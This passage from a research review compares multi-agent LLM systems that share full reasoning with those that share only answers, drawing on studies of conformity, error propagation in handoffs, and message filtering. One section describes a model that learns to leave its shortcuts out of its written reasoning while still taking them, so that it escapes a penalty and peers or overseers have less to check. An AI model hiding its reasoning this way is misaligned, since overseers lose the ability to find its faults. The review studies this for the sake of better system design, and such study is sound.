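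Shared reasoning may have helped a model correct its errors in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), where two small models read each other's reasoning. On cybersecurity questions, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 93.1%, as it corrected 20 errors and introduced one. But Gemma-2 had scored 87.9% alone, so Phi-3 could have made most of this gain by copying Gemma-2's answers. The study had no condition in which the models shared only their answers, so it can't rule this out. On networking questions, Phi-3 gained 8 points and Gemma-2 lost 1.

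The argument for sharing more than a conclusion is much stronger when agents hold different pieces of evidence. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) give the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the customer received. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only report a 50% chance of a match. Both reports are accurate, but combining them can't improve on 50%. If the agents tell each other the connector types, they know whether the connectors match.

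Chu and Shen tested two Qwen3.5 models and a small Gemma 4 model on a harder version that also involved capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities with a Bayesian rule gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

Sharing only probabilities is sometimes enough. In another of their tasks, three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and the sensors err independently. If a fault has a 50% prior probability and all three sensors indicate one, multiplying the agents' odds gives (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1 in favour of a fault, the same result as seeing the readings directly. If the agents also see the same inspection report, multiplying their odds counts it three times, so the calculation has to correct for this. With that correction, the Qwen models' probabilities gave the exact answer for all 32 combinations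 of readings.

These agents exchanged facts rather than arguments. Software copied the facts into the messages, so no agent could misstate one or draw a false inference from it. An agent could therefore give a peer the facts it lacks by sending its answer and its evidence, without the reasoning that connects them. This would provide much of the benefit that defenders of full reasoning expect, and might avoid some of the harm.

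Agents that are free to write whatever they like often leave out the facts that matter. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) assembled 65 problems in which the facts known to all the agents favour a wrong option. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge. Only one knows that the river has risen to just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

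Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1%. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they tended to agree based on what they all knew and didn't ask what the others might know. An agent that writes a rationale usually argues for its own answer and can easily leave out a fact that doesn't support it.

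Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found an even larger gap with Llama-3.1-8B. Each of five agents saw four shared criteria that favoured a decoy and two of six private criteria that favoured the right candidate. A vote among 30 separate answers was right 1.0% of the time, debate was right 18.2%, and one agent with all the evidence was right 92.5%. Debate scored below both the 25% expected from random guessing among the four candidates and the 24.8% scored by agents that received messages about a different problem. In only 6% of problems did all the agents mention all their private criteria.

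Letting the receiver ask for what it needs may work better than relying on the sender to include it. Chu and Shen limited messages to 64 tokens in a task where one agent had a table and another knew which entry mattered. The Qwen models answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the agent with the table sent as much of it as would fit, and all 100 when the other agent first asked for what it needed.

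### Reasons that leave out the real cause

A peer can catch a flaw in a model's reasoning only if the flaw is written down, and the written reasoning may omit what produced the answer. For example, if a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and the penalty accidentally applies to its written reasoning as well, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

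Developers train models on how good their responses look, which may put more pressure on rationales written for other agents than on raw chains of thought. A model that learns to write clean explanations could give its peers less to check.

This only partly weakens the case for shared reasoning, at least where the steps can establish the answer. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. If the sender in the leap-year example never mentions its rule but writes that February 1900 had 29 days, the receiver can still look up that claim. If the sender leaves that out too, a careful receiver can notice that nothing in the message supports the answer.

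The objection is much more serious for forecasts, ratings and other judgements that can't be proved in a few steps. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, slanted comments changed an agent's rating of a politician even though the agent's written reason almost never repeated the comments' claims. A peer could have checked that reason carefully and found nothing wrong with it. Sharing such a reason may be worse than sharing none, because it makes the answer more persuasive without giving the peer any sign of what went wrong.

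### How often the receiver must notice

The two sides disagree about the size of three quantities. Let a be the chance that a receiver adopts a bare wrong answer. Let b be the chance that it adopts the answer after reading a flawed rationale and failing to notice the flaw. Let d be the chance that it notices the flaw and rejects the answer. Sharing reasoning then spreads more errors than sharing only the conclusion when

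(1 − d)b > a.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. A receiver then adopts 30% of wrong answers that come without reasons. When reasons are included, it adopts 48% if it catches 20% of flaws and 12% if it catches 80%. Sharing reasons reduces the adoption of wrong answers only when d is above 0.5.

In general, sharing a rationale does less harm than sharing a bare answer when d is above 1 − a/b, so the more a rationale adds to an answer's persuasiveness, the better the receiver has to be at finding flaws. If a is still 0.3 and the rationale raises adoption only to 0.35, the receiver has to catch more than about 14% of flaws. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.6, it would have to catch more than about 83%.

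Reaching d = 0.5 overall is harder when some rationales omit the flaw. If the flaw appears in only 60% of rationales, a receiver has to catch it in 83% of those.

Experiments don't usually measure b directly. Kim and Khashabi found that models gave up 45.2% of their right answers after reading full reasoning, which is a measure of (1 − d)b. Since b can't exceed 1, the models noticed the flaw and rejected the answer at most 54.8% of the time, but they might have noticed it far less often and been hard to persuade. An experiment would have to measure separately how often models notice flaws.

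Sharing reasoning is also less likely to spread more errors than sharing a bare answer when the receiver defers heavily to bare answers. In the same experiment, a was 75.7% for the bluntest wording. At that rate, even if receivers adopted the wrong answer every time they missed a flaw, reasoning would spread more errors only if they caught fewer than 24.3% of flaws.

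## How much harm a wrong conclusion does by itself

In both of those cases the rationale matters most, because it either persuades the receiver or exposes the mistake. A third view is that a wrong conclusion causes much of the harm with or without reasons attached. A receiver that reads "29 days" may simply move its own answer towards 29, and the leap-year rule may add little. If so, most of the errors would still spread even if builders hid their agents' reasoning.

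The most detailed evidence comes from the handoff experiments of Gong and colleagues. One experiment changed the conclusion and almost nothing else, which gives some idea of what the conclusion contributes. But their standard message contained both the sender's reasoning and its answer, so the study doesn't compare sharing full reasoning with sharing only the conclusion. In a separate group of studies, peers sent only their answers.

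### Right answers lost in a handoff

Gong and colleagues took 750 questions from five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and the other three (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and a set drawn from MuSiQue) require combining facts from several passages. The sender, usually GPT-4o-mini, wrote a draft, and one of five receivers (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 or Qwen3.6-Plus) then produced the final answer. In the main comparison, the researchers kept the receiver's evidence, such as the relevant passages, the same and varied only the sender's message, which they hid, showed, or replaced with a version that reached the opposite conclusion.

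The message greatly helped a receiver with no evidence of its own, raising GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on HotpotQA from 33.1% to 67.4%. When GPT-4o-mini had the passages, the message lowered its accuracy from 72.9% to 67.2%. Across receivers with evidence, messages changed accuracy by only −0.6 points on average, because the corrections and the new errors almost cancelled out.

Receivers could find the right answer from their own evidence in 2,667 cases, counting each question once per receiver. The message overturned that answer in 297 of them, or 11.1%. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi K2.6 on database queries.

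That average understates the harm of wrong messages, because the 2,667 cases include many in which the sender was right. Of the 279 losses for which the researchers knew whether the sender was right, 250 followed a wrong message. On the database queries, the sender was wrong 92 times out of 150. GPT-4o-mini, as the receiver, got 17 of those 92 right without the message. After reading it, GPT-4o-mini got 11 of those 17 wrong and none of the other 75 right.

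In 77 of the 82 losses that Gong and colleagues checked, the receiver's new answer was the sender's wrong answer. If the messages had merely confused the receivers, and each question had five plausible wrong answers, only about a fifth of the new answers would have matched by chance.

### Changing the conclusion and keeping the reasons

To find out what the receivers were following, the researchers had another model, Qwen3.7-Max, rewrite the messages to reach the opposite conclusion in the same step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark they tested, corrupting a right conclusion lowered accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it. On HotpotQA questions that the sender had got right, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.8% with no message, 96.0% with the original message and 57.0% with the corrupted version.

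This is weaker evidence that receivers follow the conclusion than it looks, because the rewriting also changed much of the reasoning. Qwen was instructed to make the reasoning consistent with the new answer, and its rewrites kept only 60–73% of the wording and 50–71% of the names, numbers and other citations. A receiver that switched its answer may have been following the new argument.

In a second, much tighter test, the editing model changed only the final answer line and at most one sentence stating the conclusion, leaving about 97% of the text unchanged. The researchers used questions that the sender had got right and that each receiver could also get right alone. The table shows how many right answers each receiver lost.

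| Receiver | MuSiQue set | HotpotQA | Database queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 48 | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 |

Four of the nine results are statistically significant, those for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek on the two sets of passage questions. So a wrong conclusion can overturn a right answer by itself, at least for some receivers and tasks.

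Unlike a bare answer, though, an edited message included reasoning for the right answer before its wrong conclusion, so a receiver that read the steps could use them to reject the conclusion. A wrong answer with no reasoning would probably do more damage than an edited message, but less than a wrong answer with reasoning that supports it.

The gap between those two limits is large. On HotpotQA, the full rewrite lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 35.9 points over 100 questions, while the small edit lowered it by 8.9 points over 81. Even if the rewrite had made the model lose full marks on all 19 questions missing from the second test, it would still have lowered the score on the other 81 by more than 20 points. Gong and colleagues infer that the conclusion has an effect of its own and that supporting reasoning amplifies it, which seems right for GPT-4o-mini.

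The third view fits the database query results worst. On these queries, Kimi lost 32% of its right answers when it read the sender's ordinary messages, the highest rate in the study, but none when only the conclusion was wrong. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the analysis caused much of the harm in the ordinary messages, or that sound analysis protects a receiver from a wrong conclusion.

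As one of several attempts to repair wrong answers, Gong and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, deleting the final answer line and keeping the reasoning. They show the result only on a chart and give no number or significance test in the text or appendix. They say only that the largest gains came from telling the receiver exactly where the sender's answer conflicted with the evidence. Even without the answer line, the remaining steps may have revealed the answer.

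### Labels, timing and second attempts

To test whether receivers were deferring to a teammate largely regardless of content, the researchers varied the stated source of the same wrong messages. They gave these to GPT-4o-mini on 64 HotpotQA questions it could answer alone. It lost 17 right answers when the prompt attributed the message to a teammate, 16 when it attributed it to an unverified tool, and 18 when it named no source. With no message, it lost one. It still lost 16 when told that the evidence took precedence over the draft. Labels made no clear difference for DeepSeek or Kimi either, although Kimi lost so few answers (3 to 6 out of 70) that a modest effect would have been hard to see.

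Timing didn't explain the losses. When receivers answered from their own evidence first and read the message afterwards, wrong messages still overrode right answers.

The extra chance to reconsider did not explain the harm either. In another test on HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini went through the same two-step review with and without the sender's message, so the comparison is close to a control that simply asks the model again. When the sender was wrong, GPT-4o-mini got 34 questions wrong only with the message and 5 wrong only without it.

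### Quoting the right evidence and following the peer

The researchers also had receivers reason step by step, and they read that reasoning in 60 cases from DeepSeek and Kimi where a wrong message overturned a right answer. In nearly all of them, the receiver cited relevant evidence but still adopted the sender's answer.

One question was when the football club Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. The passages mention a league win in March 2005 and a cup win in December 2010. Without a message, DeepSeek gave the 2010 date. After receiving a message with the answer 2005, it quoted the passage about the league win and left out the cup win. Another question was who the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone With the Wind* was. Without a message, DeepSeek named Laurence Olivier, who was married to the actress Vivien Leigh. When the sender answered "Rhett Butler", DeepSeek treated the question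 as being about the character she played.

In these cases, the receiver seems to have started from the sender's answer and looked for a reading of the question or the evidence that would support it. An answer without reasoning could have the same effect, as in the leap-year example. One exception came when DeepSeek was asked which of two directors came from the US. It wrote that its teammate "oddly picks" the wrong one, then adopted that choice "for consistency".

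Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably protect receivers from the sender's natural mistakes. On HotpotQA it made little difference to three of the four models tested, and GPT-5.4 gave up 32% of its right answers with it, compared with 15% without it. It worked much better against conflicts the researchers injected, where the share of right answers DeepSeek gave up fell from 45% to 9%. Tests with planted errors may therefore make receivers look better at catching mistakes than they would be in practice.

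### What it costs to remove messages

A system could try to reduce this harm by removing wrong messages. On questions the sender got wrong, removing the message raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.9 points for database queries and 1.7 points for 2WikiMultihopQA. But on questions the sender got right, removing it lowered accuracy by 20.7 points for database queries and 25.4 points for 2WikiMultihopQA. Even wrong messages sometimes contained useful steps.

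A system therefore needs a detector that flags messages likely to be wrong. Let p be the detector's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. Removing the flagged messages helps when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss, or p > loss / (gain + loss).

For database queries, p has to exceed 20.7/31.6, or about 66%. For 2WikiMultihopQA, it has to exceed 25.4/27.1, or about 94%, because removing a wrong message helps so little there.

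Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector. Its precision was 91.8% on database queries, and removing the messages it flagged raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where the sender was wrong only 13% of the time, its precision was 35.0% and accuracy fell slightly, from 74.2% to 73.0%. Giving the flagged questions to a different model, without the message, led to higher accuracy on both tasks (49.3% and 76.9%). Much of that gain probably came from using more capable models.

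All of these figures come from receivers with unusually good evidence, such as the exact passages they needed, and from tasks with short answers or queries that can be scored automatically. A receiver with poor search results would have less evidence for rejecting a wrong message, but a correct message would also help it more.

### Peers that send only an answer

Wrong answers given without reasoning can also do a lot of harm. In an early benchmark, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), six simulated agents gave the same wrong answer before the tested model replied. Five large models lost an average of 23.5% of their right answers, with losses ranging from 10.0% for Llama-3.1-405B to 39.7% for Gemma2-27B.

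*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a larger test on 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The peers said things like "The answer is A." The table shows the share of right answers that the models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

| Questions | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers |
| --- | --- | --- |
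| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU) | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Adding one nearly empty sentence of justification raised the four-peer rates by only 0.1 to 3.2 points. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to give up. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that models had kept after seeing one wrong peer, four peers overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. The models also differed widely, from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU with four peers.

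Models conformed to their peers most on questions they had no good way to check. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the more accurate models were on their own, the less they conformed (a correlation of −0.92). When they reasoned before answering, they kept more of their own correct answers and accepted more correct answers from peers, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where an answer can be worked out.

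The more often receivers adopt a bare wrong answer, the less a rationale can add. With one wrong peer, the chance that a receiver does so (a in the previous section) is 42.5% on SimpleQA. Even a perfectly persuasive rationale could therefore multiply the harm by no more than 2.4, and it would spread more errors only if receivers caught fewer than 57.5% of flaws. On MMLU, a is 11.2%, so a rationale could multiply the harm by nearly nine. The third view is therefore much more plausible for obscure facts than for questions that receivers can work out.

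Other experiments that showed models only their peers' answers found less conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the wrong answers of seven peers, on tasks that ranged from comparing line lengths to logic puzzles. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned first.

Labels affected adoption here, unlike in the handoff study. Telling a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and its peers to "Group Green" cut adoption from 13.3% to 4.2%. The results might differ because a bare answer gives the receiver little to judge except its source, but the two experiments also used different labels, tasks and numbers of peers.

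Wrong answers shared without reasoning may also be more influential than right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how four small open-weight models responded to six peers who were either unanimous or split. When the peers were unanimously wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% when the peers were split. Unanimously right peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. One of their explanations is that a wrong answer without reasoning can lower a model's confidence in its own answer, while a right one doesn't help it solve a question it couldn't already solve. If so, sharing only conclusions would spread errors more effectively than corrections.

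That imbalance isn't general, however. On MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo's models corrected 59.1% of their wrong answers when four peers gave the right one, but gave up a far smaller share of their right answers when one or four peers gave a wrong one. Kim and Khashabi's models also accepted a neutrally worded correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one. Qu and colleagues themselves note that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder.

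Their models also switched from one wrong answer to another. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models that had started with a different wrong answer adopted it 56.8% of the time.

### A wrong answer from nobody

In all of these experiments somebody gives the wrong answer, so the shift could come from the speaker or from the words. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated these two causes. Six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read a short text, and answered again. The main version of the text repeated "The answer is X" six times without attributing it to anyone. X was the wrong option that the model had rated most likely.

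| Text before the second answer | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- |
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| An option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Compared with the neutral reminders, the wrong answer lowered the models' scores by 46.8 points with no speaker and by 59.7 points with the expert panel. The wrong answer alone therefore had roughly four-fifths of the panel's effect. Attributing the answer to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on weakened its effect.

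Models still lost 60.7% of their right answers when the researchers picked the wrong option at random instead of choosing a tempting one, and 65.9% when each line phrased the answer differently instead of repeating the same wording. In a separate test on two of the models, calling the lines an unrelated random string cut the loss from 97.0% to 52.0%. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the assertion as evidence and give it more or less weight depending on how it is presented.

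In a multi-agent system, an error can therefore spread without a message from a peer. A wrong answer in a shared file might be enough. When Hu and Qu placed one inside what looked like a corrupted log, the models still lost 67.7% of their right answers. Asking models how sure they are wouldn't reliably catch these errors, because those that switched gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 92%.

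These models are small, so the figures probably overstate how easily the best current models change their answers. The closest test of the best models is *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 4 Argon and 3.8 Flash on ten sentences, each with a missing word. Each model chose a word from a list many times, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked a word it had chosen less often.

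When the participants' word was one that the model often used itself, that word's share of the choices rose by 22 percentage points with one participant and by 49 with ten. With ten participants, the share rose by 30 points for a word that the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and it did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. Even the least affected model, Claude Opus 5.5, shifted by 33 points towards words it already used.

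Several words could fit most of these sentences, so a shift wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if the same pattern holds for facts, a strong receiver would ignore a peer's answer that February 1900 had 45 days and might still shift toward the more plausible wrong answer of 29.

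## Wrong answers compared with and without a wrong rationale

A wrong answer can do a lot of harm even without a rationale. To measure what the rationale adds, an experimenter has to test the same receivers on the same questions with and without it. Hao and colleagues did this in a debate among five GPT-4o agents, and then with a single peer whose wrong answer they kept fixed. They released the study in June 2026 and changed one of its main conclusions in a later revision. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

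### One debate with three second rounds

The five agents first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of academic knowledge. The researchers studied only the 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave them 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Each pair then went through three separate second rounds. In each round, the researchers showed the agent the question and its own earlier answer, and prompted it to reconsider and write out its reasoning. The re-ask control included nothing else. Conclusion-only sharing added the other four agents' answers, and full-reasoning sharing added both their answers and their reasoning. The researchers repeated the experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The table shows how often agents changed their answers.

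| What the agent saw besides its own answer | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36.98% | 39.24% |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 46.48% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 51.05% |

On MMLU-Pro, peers' answers added about 10 points to the re-ask rate, and their reasoning added another 4. The wording of the re-ask also affects the rate. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when told to reconsider and 8.8% when told to answer again. Seeing peers' answers can also make a model's own answers more stable. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07% of its MMLU-Pro answers when it reconsidered alone, but 47.83% when it saw its peers' answers.

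The agents didn't see their own earlier reasoning in the second round, so when peers shared their full reasoning, an agent read arguments for its peers' answers but none for its own unless a peer had given the same answer. This probably made the peers' reasoning more persuasive than it would have been if agents could reread their own.

### Harm and benefit after adjusting for support

To find out whether the changes were good or bad, Hao and colleagues looked at agents that had kept their answer when asked again. Of these, 1,466 had the right answer, so any change would be harmful. Another 920 had a wrong answer and at least one peer with the right one, so they could be corrected.

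The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the agents with right answers had more peers who agreed with them. Three of the four peers agreed with 52% of these agents, but with only 29% of the agents open to correction. Agents with more supporters are less likely to change their answers, so the researchers calculated what the rates would be if both groups had the same mix of support.

After this adjustment, harmful adoption was 24.4% when agents saw only answers and 32.1% when they also saw reasoning. Beneficial adoption rose from 33.1% to 40.4%. For GPT-4o in this debate, sharing full reasoning spread errors more than sharing only conclusions, by 7.7 points, but it also spread corrections more, by 7.3 points.

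The unadjusted rates show where the extra harm occurred.

| Peers who shared the receiver's answer | Harmful adoption, answers only | Harmful adoption, full reasoning | Beneficial adoption, answers only | Beneficial adoption, full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

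Most of the harm from sharing reasoning fell on correct agents with at most one supporter. With no supporters, 94 of 98 gave up the right answer. With three supporters, reasoning made almost no difference, probably because three of the four rationales argued for the answer the agent already had. Similarly, when three peers shared an agent's mistake, the agent was slightly less likely to accept the right answer after reading everyone's reasoning.

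At these rates, harmful adoptions rose from 295 with answers only to 380 with full reasoning, while beneficial adoptions rose from 349 to 445. Sharing full reasoning therefore led to 85 more right answers lost and 96 more gained, a net gain of 11 among these agents. At the adjusted rates, it would have caused a net loss, because many more agents could be harmed than corrected. The actual result was slightly positive because most of the agents that could be harmed had enough supporters to be fairly safe.

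A debate like this doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong rationale, because the agents usually read good and bad rationales together. The agents without supporters may also have faced the hardest questions, which would make them more likely to change their answers for reasons unrelated to their peers.

### Answers that changed only after reasoning

In 487 of the 5,200 pairs, the agent kept its answer when re-asked and when shown its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer when also shown the reasoning. These switches went from wrong to right in 146 pairs (30%), from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

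The 487 pairs are weaker evidence against sharing reasoning than they seem, because they leave out agents that adopted a peer's answer only when they saw no reasoning. If reasoning had only added harmful adoptions, their total would have risen by at least 166, but it rose by 85. At least 81 agents must therefore have adopted a wrong answer when they saw only answers, but not when they also saw reasoning. By the same arithmetic, at least 50 beneficial adoptions disappeared when reasoning was present.

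Some of those 81 agents may have found a flaw in a peer's reasoning, as defenders of sharing full reasoning would expect. Others may have answered differently by chance, since the researchers ran each condition only once per pair. Chance can change many answers. In related tests with one peer, the researchers selected 145 cases where GPT-4o had resisted a bare wrong answer. When they reran those cases with new calls and somewhat different prompts, GPT-4o adopted the bare wrong answer in 45.5% of them.

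The June version of the study also made conformity look more harmful than it was. It reported that 63.6% of the 960 switches caused by peers' answers alone went from right to wrong. The revised version gives 295 switches from right to wrong, slightly fewer than the 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The 63.6% matches the sum of the 295 and the 316, so it describes all switches that ended in a wrong answer, about half of which did not lower accuracy.

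### No gain for the group's vote

In the first round, the group's majority vote was right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions. Its accuracy rose to 77.35% both after the re-ask and when agents saw full reasoning, although full reasoning used 57% more tokens. When agents saw only answers, accuracy rose to 77.18%, which is eight fewer questions right.

Individual agents did improve on the questions where they had disagreed. They were right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. But many of the gains probably came from agents joining a majority that already had the right answer, which doesn't change the result of the vote.

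Results were also mixed in a smaller test that measured agents' individual accuracy on 60 GPQA-Diamond questions in groups of different sizes. Agents were about 4 points more accurate with full reasoning than with answers alone in groups of three, seven and nine, but 1.4 points less accurate in groups of five and 3.9 points less accurate in groups of eleven. With so few questions, these differences may be noise.

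Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Qwen2.5-7B agents working on hard arithmetic problems reached consensus 83.5% of the time when they read each other's shortened rationales and 73.0% of the time when they corrected themselves alone. But majority voting sometimes produced a wrong answer even when the individual exchanges had helped overall.

### One wrong peer and four kinds of message

Hao and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on 500 cases to see what a wrong rationale adds to a wrong answer. They told the receiving model that it had previously given the right answer, then showed it one peer's wrong answer. They varied only how they presented that answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the wrong rationales, and the researchers gave the same material to three receiving models.

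| Presentation of the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion without reasons | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that doesn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong rationale specific to the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a specific rationale. Adoption was higher than with the answer alone by 22.6 points for GPT-4o, 17.2 for DeepSeek and 31.0 for Qwen. This is the study's clearest evidence that a wrong rationale helps spread a wrong answer. The generic text affected the three models very differently, so it is less clear how much of the increase came from the rationale's content and how much from its length or its resemblance to an argument.

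One of the wrong rationales concerned GARCH(1,1), a standard model of how the volatility of financial returns changes over time. The rationale relied on the false premise that this model captures the tendency of falling prices to raise volatility more than rising prices do. But it also included the correct point that the model uses the squares of past shocks. Squaring removes the difference between a rise and a fall, so a receiver could have refuted the premise from the message itself.

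GPT-4o adopted 87.0% of the wrong answers that came with a specific rationale, so it noticed the flaw and rejected the answer at most 13.0% of the time. The corresponding maximums are 45.6% for Qwen and 62.8% for DeepSeek.

These adoption rates are far higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because the researchers chose cases linked to susceptibility. In another test, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus each faced three peers with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer, all without reasons, on 14,055 cases that both models had answered correctly. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in only 4.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 1.38%, even though more peers opposed them.

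Another problem is that the prompt credited GPT-4o with a right earlier answer that it hadn't given in 247 of the 500 cases. In 193 of those, it had given the same wrong answer that the peer now proposed. Nearly half the cases therefore don't test harmful adoption in the usual sense, where the receiver gives up its own right answer. DeepSeek and Qwen also received GPT-4o's supposed earlier answers instead of their own.

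All four presentations used the same cases, so these problems affect the overall rates more than the ranking. However, the messages differed in length. The bare answer takes up one line, while the published examples of generic text are about 100 to 140 words long and the specific rationale about GARCH is nearly 200. When the researchers tested different wording on 500 cases, GPT-4o adopted 63.6% of bare wrong answers and 77.8% of those with a specific rationale, a difference of 14.2 points instead of 22.6. When it reconsidered without a peer, it chose the same wrong answer 8.2% of the time.

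### A second voice in a clinical committee

Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) appear to reach a different conclusion in *Agents Catching Agents*. They tested committees of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite agents on medical questions, X-rays and intensive-care records. An agent answered each case alone, and also after one or two scripted peers had given the same wrong answer.

On questions from the US medical licensing exam, a wrong answer from one peer, given without a rationale, had no effect on the agent in any of 20 cases. When two peers gave the same wrong answer without a rationale, the agent adopted it in 15 of 40 cases. The researchers also asked the agent about support devices, such as tubes, on 150 X-rays. It read 143 correctly alone, but got 85 of those 143 wrong after two peers presented as senior radiologists gave the wrong reading.

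Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues then added reasons to the peers' answers on harder exam questions. Two peers whose reasons referred to details of the patient's case persuaded the agent 85% of the time, compared with 73% for one such peer. The researchers conclude that the second peer matters, not the reasons.

Their results don't really support that second part. When both peers gave generic reasons instead of case-specific ones, adoption was also about 73%, so removing the second peer and removing the case-specific details each lowered adoption by 12 points. On a different set of medical exam questions, each lowered it by about 10 points. On radiology reports, case-specific reasons made no clear difference, adding 3 points.

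Adding a second peer clearly mattered more when peers gave only answers. But with only one peer, a case-specific rationale may have mattered a great deal. A single peer with a bare answer persuaded nobody in 20 cases, while one with a case-specific rationale succeeded 73% of the time. Some of that gap must come from the harder questions in the test with rationales.

### Why both results can hold

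The clinical study compared case-specific reasons with generic ones, whereas the largest effects in the experiment by Hao and colleagues come from comparing a specific rationale with no reasons. When Hao and colleagues compared specific with generic text, the differences were 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Qwen. The clinical result of 12 points falls within this range.

The debate among GPT-4o agents also supports the clinical finding that the number of disagreeing peers matters. When agents saw only answers, those with the right answer switched to a peer's wrong one 6.3% of the time if one peer disagreed and 68.4% if all four did. That is a difference of 62 percentage points, whereas adding reasoning made a difference of at most 27.5. Question difficulty probably explains part of the gap between one and four peers, since an agent is more likely to be the only one with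 the right answer when a question is hard. The experiment with a single peer couldn't have detected an effect of additional peers.

A rationale can also add less once several peers agree. If two peers with generic reasons already persuade an agent 73% of the time, better reasons can add at most 27 percentage points. Comparing odds is fairer, since a rise from 73% to 85% roughly doubles the odds of adoption, as does a rise from 20% to 33%. Batra and colleagues measured persuasion on a scale based on odds and found that the effects of answers and reasoning simply added together in their Qwen agents. If that holds more widely, an answer, a rationale and a second peer may all push a receiver in the same direction, and how many percentage points each adds will depend on how far the others have already moved it.

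The wording of a bare answer can have a larger effect than either. In the clinical study, agents adopted a confident wrong answer in 42% of 100 cases and a hedged one in 14%. But Hussain and Nielbo found that four peers who each said they were absolutely certain persuaded models less often than four who only gave the answer (18.6% compared with 22.8% on MMLU).

### Why resisting peers also blocks corrections

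A developer might try to keep the benefits of sharing by telling agents to be harder to persuade. Hao and colleagues tested this on agents that saw only their peers' answers. The prompt told each agent to evaluate the question independently first and to change its answer only if it could identify a concrete reason that answer was wrong.

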